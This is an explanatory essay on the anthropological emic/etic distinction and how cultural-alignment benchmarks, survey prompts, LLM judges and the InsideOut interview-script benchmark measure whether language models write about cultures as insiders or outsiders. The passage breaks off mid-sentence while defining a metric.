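# Measuring whether language models describe cultures from an insider or an outsider standpoint

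## What insider and outsider descriptions of a culture are

Anthropologists distinguish two ways of describing a culture. An emic description uses the categories that the culture's own members use and find meaningful. An etic description uses an observer's categories, usually chosen to compare cultures. The distinction dates from the 1950s, and for most of its history it was applied to books and articles by human researchers. It is now also relevant to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people use them to learn about life in places they have never seen. A model can get every fact about a country right and still write about it as a visitor would, explaining what residents take for granted and dwelling on festivals and traditional dress when residents would mention rent or exam season. Measuring this difference requires defining it carefully, and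 anthropologists disagreed for decades about how to do so.

### Pike and Harris

The American linguist Kenneth Pike coined the terms "emic" and "etic" from "phonemic" and "phonetic" (Mostowlansky and Rota, 2020, *Emic and etic*). Phonetics catalogues the sounds that humans make, using one notation for all languages. Phonemics identifies which differences between sounds matter to the speakers of one language. For example, a Scot and a Londoner pronounce the r in "great" differently, so a phonetician writes down two sounds. English speakers hear the same word both times, so phonemics treats the two sounds as one unit. But changing the r in "rip" to an l produces a different word, "lip", so phonemics treats r and l as separate units. Researchers have to find out from speakers which differences matter, because they can't tell from a recording alone.

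In 1954 Pike shortened "phonetic" and "phonemic" to "etic" and "emic" and applied the terms to human behaviour in general. An etic study of speech might start from a ready-made list (statements, orders, promises) and look for each item in every society. An emic study examines one culture at a time, without such a list, to find out which acts its members treat as distinct. Pike gave the example of two identical statements in a parliament, one made by a speaker who wants to pass a bill and the other by a speaker who is filibustering it. An etic list would classify them as the same act, although anyone in the chamber would see them as opposites. Pike compared the two kinds of account to the two pictures in a stereoscope and thought a researcher needed both, though he believed the emic one went deeper.

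Marvin Harris, the anthropologist who did most to spread the terms, had a different purpose for them than Pike. In his programme, cultural materialism, he looked for the causes of customs in economics, ecology and technology. In *History and Significance of the Emic/Etic Distinction*, Harris (1976) objected that Pike treated etic categories as "mere stepping stones", which the observer needs at the start and then replaces one by one with the members' own. Harris thought etic analysis had its own goal, which was to find patterns that exist whether or not anyone in the society has them in mind. He defined an emic statement as one that rests on distinctions the actors themselves regard as appropriate. An etic statement rests on distinctions that the community of scientific observers judges appropriate, and the actors may well reject the statement.

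Mostowlansky and Rota retell Harris's best-known case, which concerns calves in southern India. Farmers told Harris that they fed and treated all calves alike, but statistics showed that male calves were significantly more likely to die. The farmers said this was because males were weaker. Harris argued that farmers were pulling male calves away from their mothers' teats, because local farming had no use for male draught animals and Hindu practice forbade slaughtering cattle. If he was right, a description based only on what the farmers said would leave out the culling, and one based only on death rates would not show that the farmers do not see themselves as people who kill calves.

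Pike and Harris debated the issue in person in 1988, before an estimated six hundred anthropologists in Phoenix, Arizona. Pike's most damaging point was that scientists are also shaped by the categories they have learned, so an "etic" category is only the emic category of a scientific community. Harris answered that anyone who accepted this would have to give up hope of a science of human social life, and that scientists' categories are special because scientists build them to compare all societies. His reply explains why comparative categories are worth having, but it does not seem to show that any particular one is free of its makers' background. The same doubt applies to every scheme for scoring text about cultures, because the people who write these schemes also have backgrounds that may shape their categories.

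Anthropologists largely dropped the dispute after that, as the field lost interest in Harris's kind of science, and "emic" survived as a loose word for the informant's point of view. But one of Harris's points is still useful. He held that emic and etic describe the observer's procedure, and that this made them better terms than "insider" and "outsider". Mostowlansky and Rota similarly quote the religion scholar Steven Sutcliffe, who says the distinction concerns "how, rather than by whom" knowledge is constructed. A foreign ethnographer can write an emic account after enough work, and a villager with a sociology degree can write an etic account of the village.

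A language model did not grow up in any culture, but its text can still read as if the author were writing from inside or outside one. This apparent position is the text's standpoint, and it can be studied without settling whether the model is an insider to any culture.

### Categories that do not fit

The psychologist John Berry uses the term "imposed etic" for an observer's category applied to a culture without checking that it fits there. In his chapter in the volume that Headland, Pike and Harris published after the Phoenix meeting, he contrasts it with a "derived etic", a category that researchers reach only after studying each culture in its own terms and finding what the cultures share. According to Lancaster University's *Emic-etic distinction*, psychologists taking the etic approach typically try out Western models and instruments on contrasting cultures. This risks imposing categories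 that don't fit, because a questionnaire produces scores whether or not the people answering it divide up their lives the way its items do.

Researchers can catch an imposed etic by listening to how people interpret a question. *Outsider Indigenous Research* (Darling, 2016) describes six months in a Yucatec Maya village in Mexico, studying how people solve everyday problems and whether maths teaching there builds on it. One interview question was "How do you use math in everyday life?" While going through the transcripts with people from the village, Darling gradually replaced it with "How do you improvise in everyday life?" The first question relied on villagers thinking of their problem-solving as mathematics, while the second let a cilantro farmer or a moto taxi driver talk about what they actually did. Darling, who is white and American-born, was still an outsider with an outsider's research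 question, but had changed the category used to ask about it.

In *From the Native's Point of View*, the anthropologist Clifford Geertz (1974) preferred the terms "experience-near" and "experience-distant", which he borrowed from the psychoanalyst Heinz Kohut. An experience-near concept is one that people might naturally use to say what they and those around them see, feel or think, while an experience-distant concept is one that specialists use for their own purposes. "Love" is experience-near, and "object cathexis", a psychoanalyst's term for emotional investment in someone, is experience-distant. "Caste" is near for Hindus, while "social stratification" is distant for almost everybody. Because nearness is a matter of degree ("fear" is nearer than "phobia"), these terms suit texts better than a strict division into emic and etic, since most texts mix the two.

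Geertz also refused to rank experience-near and experience-distant concepts. He thought that writers who use only the first get lost in local detail, and that those who use only the second end up with jargon. He wanted to avoid both an ethnography of witchcraft written by a witch and one written by a geometer. For example, the Balinese word *lek* is usually translated as "shame", but Geertz thought it was closer to stage fright, the fear that one will botch a public performance and the private person will show through the role. "Stage fright" is also an outsider's phrase, but he arrived at it by asking how *lek* works in Balinese life rather than settling for the nearest English word.

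People rarely notice that they have experience-near concepts. Geertz gives the example of "hippopotamus", which seems to people who use the word to be the only thing you could call the animal. Members of a culture therefore leave much of what they know unsaid among themselves, so a text that spells it all out can sound foreign even when it contains no mistakes.

### Whether insiders know better

The case for insiders is old. Franz Boas, a founder of American anthropology, thought that material from a trained native had an "immeasurable advantage of trustworthiness". *Denaturalizing Ethnographic Epistemology* reviews the arguments of later supporters of "native voice", who added that such a researcher communicates more competently, has more legitimacy, and can speak from a community rather than only for it. The case for outsiders, which is about as familiar, is that a stranger has no side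 in local quarrels and can see what locals overlook out of habit.

In *Insiders and Outsiders*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1972) sought to explain the insider and outsider doctrines before judging whether either was true. He argued that in times of social conflict, groups tend to claim privileged access to knowledge about themselves and to say that outsiders are incapable of it. His main case was the call for a "black social science" in the United States. The complementary Outsider doctrine is that detachment gives access to such knowledge. Merton objected that both doctrines rely on a single status, when everyone has several. A black sociologist may also be a woman, a Catholic and a surgeon's daughter, and so an insider to some of the people she studies and an outsider to others, or both at once to the same person. He expected knowledge to come from exchange between insiders and outsiders.

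Narayan (1993), in *How Native Is a "Native" Anthropologist?*, draws on her own experience to reject the label "native" anthropologist. Colleagues apply it to her because she grew up in Bombay with an Indian father and a German-American mother. In the Himalayan foothills where she did fieldwork, villagers introduced her as a local woman, as someone from Bombay, or, at weddings where a foreign guest would add prestige, as a visitor from America. Because her unusual family might explain this, she also discusses M. N. Srinivas, a Brahman from Mysore who trained at Oxford and then studied a village in his own region. The headman scolded him for shaving after his ritual bath instead of before it, and the villagers, though they liked him, hid their scandals over sex and money from him.

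Insider knowledge is still real, and an episode from Narayan's childhood is good evidence for it. When she visited her father's home town, she knew not to touch the Brahman cook as he bent to serve the food, but she could not have explained why in terms of "purity and pollution", as an anthropologist would. When she learned the theory years later, it gave her a new understanding of what she already knew. So as a child she knew something that a visitor might have needed weeks to learn, and the outsider's vocabulary was still useful, even to her. Her knowledge also came from one particular position in Indian society, that of a guest being served, and the cook might have described the rule differently.

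An outsider description can still be correct. Darling credits etic approaches with making comparison between cultures possible. To find out whether women marry later in Iran or in Italy, for example, a researcher needs a definition of marriage that works in both. Darling credits emic approaches with respecting a community's perspective and tending to bring out new and finer-grained findings. They suit tasks such as writing a health leaflet for a village, which needs the village's own words for the illness. Outsider description goes wrong when a writer presents outside categories as the members' own, or when readers can never get any other kind of description.

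### The Nacirema

*Body Ritual among the Nacirema* (Miner, 1956), a satirical article in *American Anthropologist*, illustrates an outside standpoint by describing Americans as if they were an unfamiliar people. It reports that they believe the human body is ugly and prone to disease, and that they try to avert this through ritual. Every house has at least one shrine, with a charm-box in the wall that holds so many magical packets that the owners forget what they were for. Each member of the family bows daily before a small font below the box and mingles different sorts of holy water. The worshipper then performs a mouth-rite, moving a bundle of hog hairs and magical powders about the mouth in a series of formal gestures. Once or twice a year, the people visit a "holy-mouth-man", who enlarges the holes in their teeth with awls and probes and packs them with magical materials.

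"Nacirema" is "American" spelled backwards. The shrine is a bathroom, the charm-box is a medicine cabinet, the font is a sink, and the holy-mouth-man is a dentist. An American describing the same routine to a friend might say, "I washed my face, brushed my teeth, and couldn't find the ibuprofen behind all the old prescriptions."

The two accounts differ in several ways, and the easiest to notice is voice. Voice is the part of standpoint that shows in the wording, namely who is "we" and who is "they", and what the writer explains or assumes the reader knows. Miner writes of "the natives" and explains what people do at a sink, while the American says "I" and explains nothing.

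Choice of content is separate. It covers which features of a culture a text mentions and how much weight it gives each one. Miner acknowledges that the Nacirema have a highly developed market economy and spend much of their time on economic pursuits, but he devotes nearly all of his five-page article to ritual. The American's version mentions a missing packet of ibuprofen and does not mention ritual.

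Descriptions also differ in their explanatory frame, meaning whose concepts they use to explain what people do. Americans brush their teeth to prevent cavities. Miner reports this reason (in the client's view, he writes, the treatment is supposed to arrest decay), but he presents it as a belief and gives his own explanation in terms of magic and masochism. When the natives are "very vague" about why they keep old packets in the charm-box, he assumes that the packets protect the worshipper. An American would explain that people forget to throw them out. Edward Said's *Orientalism*, a 1978 book on Western writing about the East, is largely a study of frames like Miner's.

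The last aspect, recognition, is whether members of the culture accept the description as true to their life. This takes more than working out what the description refers to. An American who realizes that the "mouth-rite" is toothbrushing will still deny performing a mouth-rite. Researchers can find out whether members accept a description by asking them. Qualitative researchers do this through member checking, in which they take their data or interpretations back to the people concerned.

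Miner's article takes the outsider standpoint in all four aspects, which makes it a vivid but slightly misleading example. These invented variants show that small changes can shift some aspects to the insider standpoint without shifting the others.

| Text | Voice | Choice of content | Explanatory frame | Would Americans recognise it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Each morning we bow before the charm-box and perform the mouth-rite." | Inside | Outside | Outside | No |
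| "Americans usually brush their teeth twice a day, to prevent cavities." | Outside | Inside | Inside | Yes |
| An essay by "us Americans" on Thanksgiving, the Fourth of July and nothing else | Inside | Outside | Inside | Each sentence, yes; as a picture of their life, no |

A test that counted pronouns would pass the charm-box sentence and fail the one about cavities, which would be correct only as a judgement of voice. A test that checked facts would detect no errors in the holiday essay. Asking members whether they recognise a description is not a sufficient test either. Harris's farmers would presumably have rejected his account of the calves, even though it may have been correct. Members also disagree with one another. An American who cannot afford a dentist may not recognise a description in which everybody goes twice a year, even if the neighbours do.

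The writer's standpoint should also be distinguished from that of the intended reader. Suppose an American family writes a note telling an exchange student that the painkillers are in the cabinet over the sink, the tap water is safe to drink, and people here shower in the morning. Because the reader is foreign, the note explains things no American would need to be told, but the family still writes as insiders.

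The reverse also happens. Narayan once sat in a village audience while a woman who had visited her son in New Jersey described America. The woman said that people there ate "round breads" in three sizes with vegetables and masalas smeared on top, and that the shops had plastic bags you could rip off like leaves from a tree. She was describing pizza as an outsider, using concepts her listeners shared. They would have understood her without explanation, while an American would have laughed.

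Anyone judging a model's answers will often face this ambiguity. If a person types, in English, "What happens at a Tamil wedding?", a model may reasonably answer as if the person has never been to one. Explanation in the reply is then weak evidence of an outsider standpoint. It is stronger evidence when the question makes clear that the reader is Tamil, or when the model is supposed to be speaking as one Tamil to another. In either case, the frame and the choice of content are better evidence, since a writer can explain a wedding to a stranger in the family's own terms and include details an insider would mention, such as an argument over the caterer.

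### Prompts, personas, judges and kappa

Attempts to measure standpoint in language models rely on tools such as prompts and personas. A prompt is the text a person gives a model, including a question and any instructions about how to answer. A persona is an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a 35-year-old teacher in Lagos. Personas matter here because they can easily change the voice of a text. A model given one can immediately start writing "we", whether or not its choice of content and its frame also change.

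Human raters are slow and expensive, so many researchers label the answers with an LLM judge, a large language model instructed to label or score another model's output. The instructions might define an insider and an outsider text and ask for one label or the other. The judge can label thousands of texts in an afternoon. But it uses whatever categories its instructions contain, so Pike's doubt about scientists' categories also applies to the judge. It may also have learned about the culture from much the same writing as the model being tested.

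Whether the raters are people, models or one of each, a first check is whether they agree. Raw agreement flatters them, because two raters who both say "outsider" nearly every time will agree often by luck. Kappa, a measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the share of texts on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

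Suppose two raters label 100 texts. Both choose "outsider" for 70 texts and "insider" for 10. They disagree on the other 20, with each rater choosing "outsider" for ten of them. They agree on 80 texts, so the observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.80. Each rater has used "outsider" 80 times and "insider" 20 times. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would both say "outsider" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the texts and both say "insider" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, which is only fair agreement by a common rule of thumb. If each rater had instead used both labels 50 times, with the same 80 agreements, $p_e$ would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.60. Reporting only "80% agreement" therefore omits how much agreement would be expected by chance.

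Kappa measures only whether raters agree, not whether their labels are correct. Two raters who both relied on pronouns could reach a kappa of 1 and still wrongly label the charm-box sentence an insider description because it uses "we".

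## What existing cultural alignment benchmarks measure and miss

Some benchmarks on language models and culture test cultural alignment, which is how closely a model's answers match those common in a given population, usually a country. Others test knowledge of cultural facts. Most do not test whether a model writes from an insider or outsider standpoint, so a model can score well on either kind while describing a culture as an outsider. Alignment scores also change with details of format that should not matter.

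### How a survey test works

The benchmarks usually take their questions from one of two surveys. The World Values Survey is based on interviews with samples of the public in many countries about religion, work, politics and morals. Its latest completed wave ran from 2017 to 2022. The Values Survey Module grew out of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's analysis of questionnaires from IBM employees. It has 24 questions, from which researchers calculate six scores per country, including individualism and "power distance", which is roughly how far people accept unequal power.

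Researchers first choose questions that make sense everywhere. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker et al., 2026) uses 101 questions from the World Values Survey and leaves out those about particular party systems, local institutions and people's own neighbourhoods. This selection is reasonable for comparing countries, but residents talk a great deal about local politics and their neighbours, so it removes much of what an insider would choose to talk about.

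Some studies reword survey questions because a model that gets a personal question may reply that it is an AI and has no feelings. *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), an early test of ChatGPT, changed the second-person wording of Hofstede's questions. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), which compares OpenAI and DeepSeek models with the United States and China, replaces "Do you feel" with "Does the average person feel". This makes an answer more likely, but it also changes a question that a member of a culture answers about herself into one that an observer answers about a population.

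The prompt then names a country and restricts the form of the answer. One prompt in *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), by Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, tells the model to reply "from the perspective of an American person" and rate the importance of moderation from 1 to 5, giving only a number. Some researchers repeat the questionnaire to simulate a group of respondents. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, each completed 50 surveys per country for six countries and 50 more with no country named.

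The last step is to compare the model's answers with those of real people. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) illustrates this with a question, asked in Swahili, about whether people have a duty to society to have children. In the example, Kenyans average 8 out of 10 and the model answers 4, so the error is (8 − 4) / 8, or 50%. Because the formula divides by the human average, the same gap would count as a 100% error if the Kenyans averaged 4 and the model answered 8.

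Wedgwood and colleagues use a distance *d* that runs from 0 to 1 and compares the model's answer with the whole spread of human answers. They then calculate whether naming the country brought the model closer:

$$\text{directional alignment} = d(B, H) - d(R, H)$$

*B* is the model's answer to the plain English question, *R* is its answer after the prompt is changed, and *H* is the distribution of human answers. If the distance from *H* falls from 0.40 for *B* to 0.30 for *R*, directional alignment is 0.10. Some distance nearly always remains because people disagree. When 62% of a country says yes and 38% says no, a model that answers yes is 0.38 away, and no single answer can get closer.

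The best-known result of such tests is that models lean towards the values of a few rich countries. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao et al., 2023) found that the answers of five OpenAI models were closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté tested ten models from American, European and Chinese companies and found that they leaned towards the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, wherever the model came from.

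### Quizzes on cultural facts

Benchmarks in the other family consist of questions about a country's food, holidays or customs, and the score is the share that the model answers correctly. BLEnD covers everyday knowledge in 16 regions and 13 languages, and CulturalBench uses questions that people wrote and other people checked. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach to the trait lists of early anthropology.

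These quizzes catch failures, since a model that doesn't know what people in Algiers eat for breakfast will not describe breakfast there well. But an outsider can learn the answers, as people do for a citizenship test, so a high score doesn't show that a model describes a culture from an insider's standpoint.

*Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha et al., 2025) calls this approach the "trivia-centered paradigm" and gives examples of what it misses. In one, which concerns the choice of content, models asked about West Java kept mentioning seblak, a spicy dish made with softened crackers. Each mention might be a correct answer, so an accuracy score would not reveal that the model had little else to offer. Another example concerns voice. "Good question!" can be grammatical in Korean but sound awkward as the start of a reply, because it follows an English conversational habit. Similarly, Koreans often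 begin an email to a superior with a remark about the season or the weather, which few benchmarks of email writing would check.

Oh and colleagues also object to separating "cultural" tests from supposedly neutral ones. They cite Singh and colleagues, who found that 28% of questions in MMLU, a widely used general knowledge exam, require culturally sensitive knowledge. They propose examining the cultural assumptions in every evaluation, which is much more work than writing better cultural tests.

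### Matching the average from outside

On the Kenyan question about children, a model can score perfectly on alignment and still write from an outsider's standpoint. Suppose it answers, "8. In Kenyan culture, children are traditionally regarded as a blessing, and large families play a central role in community life." The number matches the average exactly, but the explanation describes Kenyans from outside, with a general statement about tradition that few Kenyans would need to hear.

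Now suppose that another model, told to answer as a woman in Nairobi, writes, "3. My aunts bring it up every Christmas when we go upcountry, and then it's January and they aren't the ones paying school fees." By the formula above, its error is about 63%. But the voice is an insider's, the content comes from daily life, and the reason is one that a parent might give. A Kenyan who would have chosen 8 could disagree with her and still recognise her, perhaps as a niece. (Both answers are invented.)

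Survey tests normally hide such differences because they require only a number, but models sometimes write more. When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked Gemini to imagine an ideal job as a Dutch person, it described organising bike tours past cheese factories, windmills and tulip fields, with an occasional stop for craft beer. Llama began several of its replies as a Russian with "Comrade". Gemini wrote in the first person, as a member of the culture would, but the details it chose were those of a tourist brochure. An alignment score counts only the number on the scale, which could still have matched Dutch people's answers perfectly.

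Wedgwood and colleagues provide more systematic evidence that alignment does not require an insider standpoint. They gave four models the same questions in several framings, for 13 combinations of country and language. In one framing, the user mentions being from the country. In another, the model must answer as if it were from there, and in a third, it must predict how someone from there would answer. The table gives the average directional alignment for each framing.

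| Model | User is from the country | Answer as a person from there | Predict how a person from there would answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

For three of the four models, the observer's framing worked best. It beat the persona in all 13 combinations with GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but did so in only seven with Claude. The gains were modest (GPT-5.4's average distance from the human answers fell from 0.343 to 0.270). Every prompt, including the one asking for a prediction, also told the model to choose the option that "best matches your view" if it was unsure, which is an odd instruction for a prediction task.

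The models also did well where one would expect a well-read foreigner to. They improved most on religion, and did well on Jordan, Egypt, India and China, whose survey answers differ strongly from the models' defaults. They improved little on trust in institutions, and little or not at all on Britain, Canada and the United States, where they had less to adjust. A model can do quite well on such a test by knowing broad differences between countries, such as that Jordanians are more religious than Canadians.

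### Prompt language and stated perspective

If models learn an insider's view of a culture from what its members write in their own language, asking in that language might bring it out. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté tested this with 63 survey items, 24 from Hofstede and 39 from the World Values Survey, and paired 11 countries with 11 languages. First-language speakers corrected the translations. Ten models answered every item twelve times in each of four prompt variants, giving 332,640 answers.

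One variant used the local language and stated no perspective. The researchers dropped it from most of the analysis because models switched between answering as people and as machines. GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure time "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", explaining in the second case that an AI doesn't need any. The remaining variants asked in the local language for the perspective of "a human" or of a person from the country, or asked in English for the perspective of a person from the country.

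Changing the prompt's language moved the models' answers about as much as naming a nationality, but the resulting answers matched real people's less closely. For example, the correlation across countries between the models' scores and human scores on Hofstede's individualism measure averaged 0.36 when only the language changed, 0.59 when the prompt used the local language and named the nationality, and 0.78 when it named the nationality in English. Across the whole study, using both cues was no better than naming the nationality in English.

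Neither cue removed the models' defaults. For example, the models rated homosexuality as highly justifiable in most settings, although people's answers to this question differ greatly between countries.

English may do so well because models learned much of what they know about other countries from English text. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté discuss earlier work by Kharchenko and colleagues, who suspected this and warned that it could lead to stereotypes, since the knowledge would come from an outsider's perspective. The result doesn't prove this, because models may instead follow instructions better in English. They did give usable replies more often when the prompt was in English.

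Older results on prompt language were mixed too. In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues (2024) compared models with individual respondents to the World Values Survey in Egypt and the United States. When the questions were in Arabic instead of English, GPT-3.5's match with Egyptians rose from 47.1% to 50.2%, but the match for LLaMA-2, which was trained mostly on English, fell from 48.0% to 44.7%.

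### Putting "emic" into the prompt

The same paper contains an early attempt to use the emic/etic distinction on a language model. The researchers built 303 personas for each country from real respondents, with each person's region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. A model had to answer 30 questions as each persona, and the score depended on how close it came to what that respondent had said. On a question with *n* ordered options, the "soft" score was

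$$1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{n - 1}$$

where *ŷ* is the number of the option the model chose and *y* the one the person chose. Being one step off on a five-option question therefore earned 0.75. A "hard" score counted only exact matches. The researchers excluded questions on which the matching Egyptian and American had agreed, so that a model could not score well by giving answers common to both countries.

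"Anthropological prompting" instructed the model to reason like an anthropologist after long fieldwork. The prompt explained emic and etic perspectives and listed factors to consider, including cultural context, social and economic background, personal values and experience, and time and place. For GPT-3.5, prompted in English and compared with the Egyptian respondents, the soft score rose from 0.483 to 0.510 and the hard score from 0.244 to 0.284. Scores also became more even across social classes and education levels.

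It's hard to attribute this improvement to the word "emic". The new prompt had the model reason before answering, while the ordinary one asked only for an option number, so the reasoning alone may have helped. The new instructions also included much besides the emic/etic distinction. The score depended only on the model's final option, whatever standpoint it took while reasoning. Three of the paper's four authors later co-wrote *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, which lists the method among those that keep "the flawed premise" that surveys or prompts can distil a culture.

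### Whether the scores are stable

A test of alignment should give roughly the same result when the questionnaire's layout changes. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, checked this with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 180 survey questions with answers from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options, or had the model reply with an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than that, so a researcher could mistake the effect of a reversed list for a cultural difference.

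They found similar effects when they hid the cultural question inside a task. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated the results. Asking a model to explain its reasons before rating changed the ratings significantly on three of Hofstede's six dimensions. Assigning it the role of a hiring manager, job applicant or career coach also changed the ratings significantly on three dimensions, but not all the same ones.

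Khan and colleagues also tested whether prompts can steer a model towards a country. With a persona prompt adapted from the 2024 Egyptian study, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from one another. A prompt that software had optimised on half of the questions reduced the ratio to 1.94. By this measure, Turkish answers would still be a better guide to Nigerian opinion than the answers of a model told to respond as a Nigerian. The ratio may exaggerate the problem, because averages over many people tend towards the middle of a scale, while a model picks one option.

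Mazeika and colleagues claim that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues also found a ranking of countries when they gave the model four options that all expressed a preference. When they added a neutral fifth option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

Defenders can point out that the answers are not simply random. When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté repeated an identical prompt, about 87% of the replies agreed with the most common one. The instability comes mainly from wording and format, which researchers can vary on purpose and report. Khan and colleagues themselves deny that such evaluations are "fundamentally invalid", and recommend that researchers preregister their designs and try to disprove their own results. The models they tested are also now old. None of this directly concerns standpoint, but a standpoint test that relies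 on one wording of one prompt would have the same weakness.

### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

Anthropological critics object that researchers measure culture without defining it, a problem that would remain even if every score were stable. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 90 papers on culture and language models and found none that explicitly defined culture. Researchers used proxies instead; of 90 papers, 37 used a geographical region, 35 a language and 17 both.

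Adilazuarda and colleagues connect this to Geertz's distinction between thin and thick description. A thin description reports from outside what a group believes, while a thick one includes the group's own explanations of what they do and why. "Kenyans average 8 out of 10 on the duty to have children" is thin because it leaves out their explanations, even though every answer behind it came from a Kenyan.

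*Hire Your Anthropologist!* looks at individual benchmarks and finds six recurring faults. It covers 20 hand-picked benchmarks, though its table has 21 rows, and does not claim that they represent the field. The right-hand column below adds the aspect of standpoint that each fault affects most.

| Fault | Benchmarks marked, of 21 | Aspect of standpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on Reddit, X or Wikipedia, whose users are disproportionately Western, male and urban | 20 | Choice of content |
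| Letting a few annotators represent a whole group | 16 | Recognition |
| Reducing moral judgement to survey scales | 7 | Explanatory frame |
| Treating a country as a culture | 6 | Recognition |
| Assuming that members agree | 6 | Recognition |
| Removing the context of a situation | 4 | Voice and explanatory frame |

The counts are only a rough guide because the table leaves out some problems. It does not mark NormAd, a benchmark of etiquette in 75 countries, as treating countries as cultures. The text criticises BBQ, a test of stereotypes, for lacking context, but the table does not record this.

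Reducing answers to scales is probably the most serious problem for measuring standpoint. Two people can both choose 8, one because children are a gift from God and the other because someone has to pay for pensions, but the scale discards those reasons, which would show whose concepts a model is using. Treating a country as a culture causes a different problem. A description that fits the Kenyan average may be unrecognisable to a Turkana herder or a Muslim family in Mombasa, and a single national score cannot show that they would reject it.

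The authors recommend "participatory and emic" evaluation, in which members of a community help write the scenarios and check the scoring categories. They also want benchmarks to record disagreement among members instead of replacing it with a majority vote.

### The case for shared questions

Researchers who use surveys know about most of these problems. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté call equating culture with country "a gross simplification", but think it has merits when the aim is to compare broad effects. Adilazuarda and colleagues consider contrasting "Western" culture with the rest sociologically problematic, but useful in practice for showing that models represent some places badly. Surveys also have the advantage of taking their human answers from large samples of the population, while some benchmarks rely on a handful of annotators.

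The best argument for surveys is that comparison requires shared questions. To find out whether a model is closer to Dutch or Egyptian opinion, researchers have to ask Dutch people, Egyptians and the model the same questions. If each community wrote its own test, a score of 70% in one country and 50% in another might mean only that the second test was harder. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* concedes that surveys remain attractive because they allow comparison at scale, across populations and models.

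However, the survey questions are less uniform across countries than they seem. In the English version of the World Values Survey, respondents judge whether "having casual sex" is justifiable. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté noticed that the German version refers to sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic one to sex outside marriage. Interviewers in Egypt and Iran did not ask the question. Even identical wording can produce different numbers for reasons unrelated to opinion. Oh and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of a satisfaction scale while Americans readily gave high scores. In such cases the survey risks an imposed etic, and a model's match with the national average partly reflects the translation or how people tend to use rating scales.

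These are reasons to choose questions carefully, but the argument for comparison still stands. However, comparison requires only a shared question, not a shared list of possible answers. A researcher could ask people or models in every country what they do on an ordinary Sunday and let them answer at any length. Their answers could then include the voice, content and explanations that a number leaves out.

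## Interview scripts in ten countries: the InsideOut benchmark

An interview script is a useful kind of open answer for studying standpoint, because the interviewer has to take some position towards the person answering. A reporter in Lusaka who asks a dancer "Are you working on Independence Day?" could be local, while one who asks "How do Zambians celebrate their independence?" is probably a visitor. In *InsideOut*, Wan, Chen and Chang (2026) had five language models write scripts like these and counted how often the interviewer sounded like an outsider. (The first posted version, *Which Cultural Lens Do Models Adopt?* (2025), called the benchmark CultureLens.) On average, this happened in 11% of the scripts set in the United States and 57% of those set in nine other countries. The researchers then narrowed the gap, but mostly by making the interviewer sound like an outsider everywhere,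 which isn't obviously an improvement.

### The prompts and the judge

Each prompt tells a model to write a full interview, questions and answers, about culture in a particular country. One of the four templates, filled in for Zambia, starts "You are a journalist conducting on-the-ground interviews about Zambian cultures in Zambia" and then introduces an interviewee, such as Chipo, a 30-year-old female dancer. The countries are the United States, Mexico, Cuba, China, India, Pakistan, the United Arab Emirates, Russia, Zambia and Papua New Guinea. Each country has four names (two male, two female), and the interviewee can have any of five ages and five occupations (student, entrepreneur, artist, dancer or writer). Combining every template, country, name, age and occupation gives 4 × 10 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 4,000 prompts, or 400 per country, all in English.

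No prompt gives the reporter a nationality. In the persona tests of the previous section, researchers told the model who to be, but here the model has to invent the reporter itself. The benchmark is meant to show what kind of reporter it invents by default.

An LLM judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, then reads each script and answers yes or no to whether anything in the interviewer's wording suggests a person from outside the interviewee's culture. The script counts as outsider if the answer is yes and insider otherwise. The judge's prompt doesn't define either standpoint. Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) added definitions in *Not What, But How* when they adapted the prompt for answers to Reddit questions.

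Because of this wording, a script counts as insider whenever the judge finds no sign of an outsider. An interviewer who asks "When did you start dancing?" and "Who taught you?" counts as an insider without having shown any membership of the dancer's culture. Wan and colleagues' best-known claim is that models adopt "insider tones" in over 88% of American scripts, but this result shows only that the models avoided sounding foreign in those scripts.

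### Three metrics

The Cultural Externality Percentage (CEP) is the share of a country's scripts that the judge labels as outsider. For GPT-4o, it ranges from 6.50% for the United States to 72.53% for Papua New Guinea.

The Cultural Perspective Deviation, or CPD, is the standard deviation of a model's CEPs across the *n* countries:

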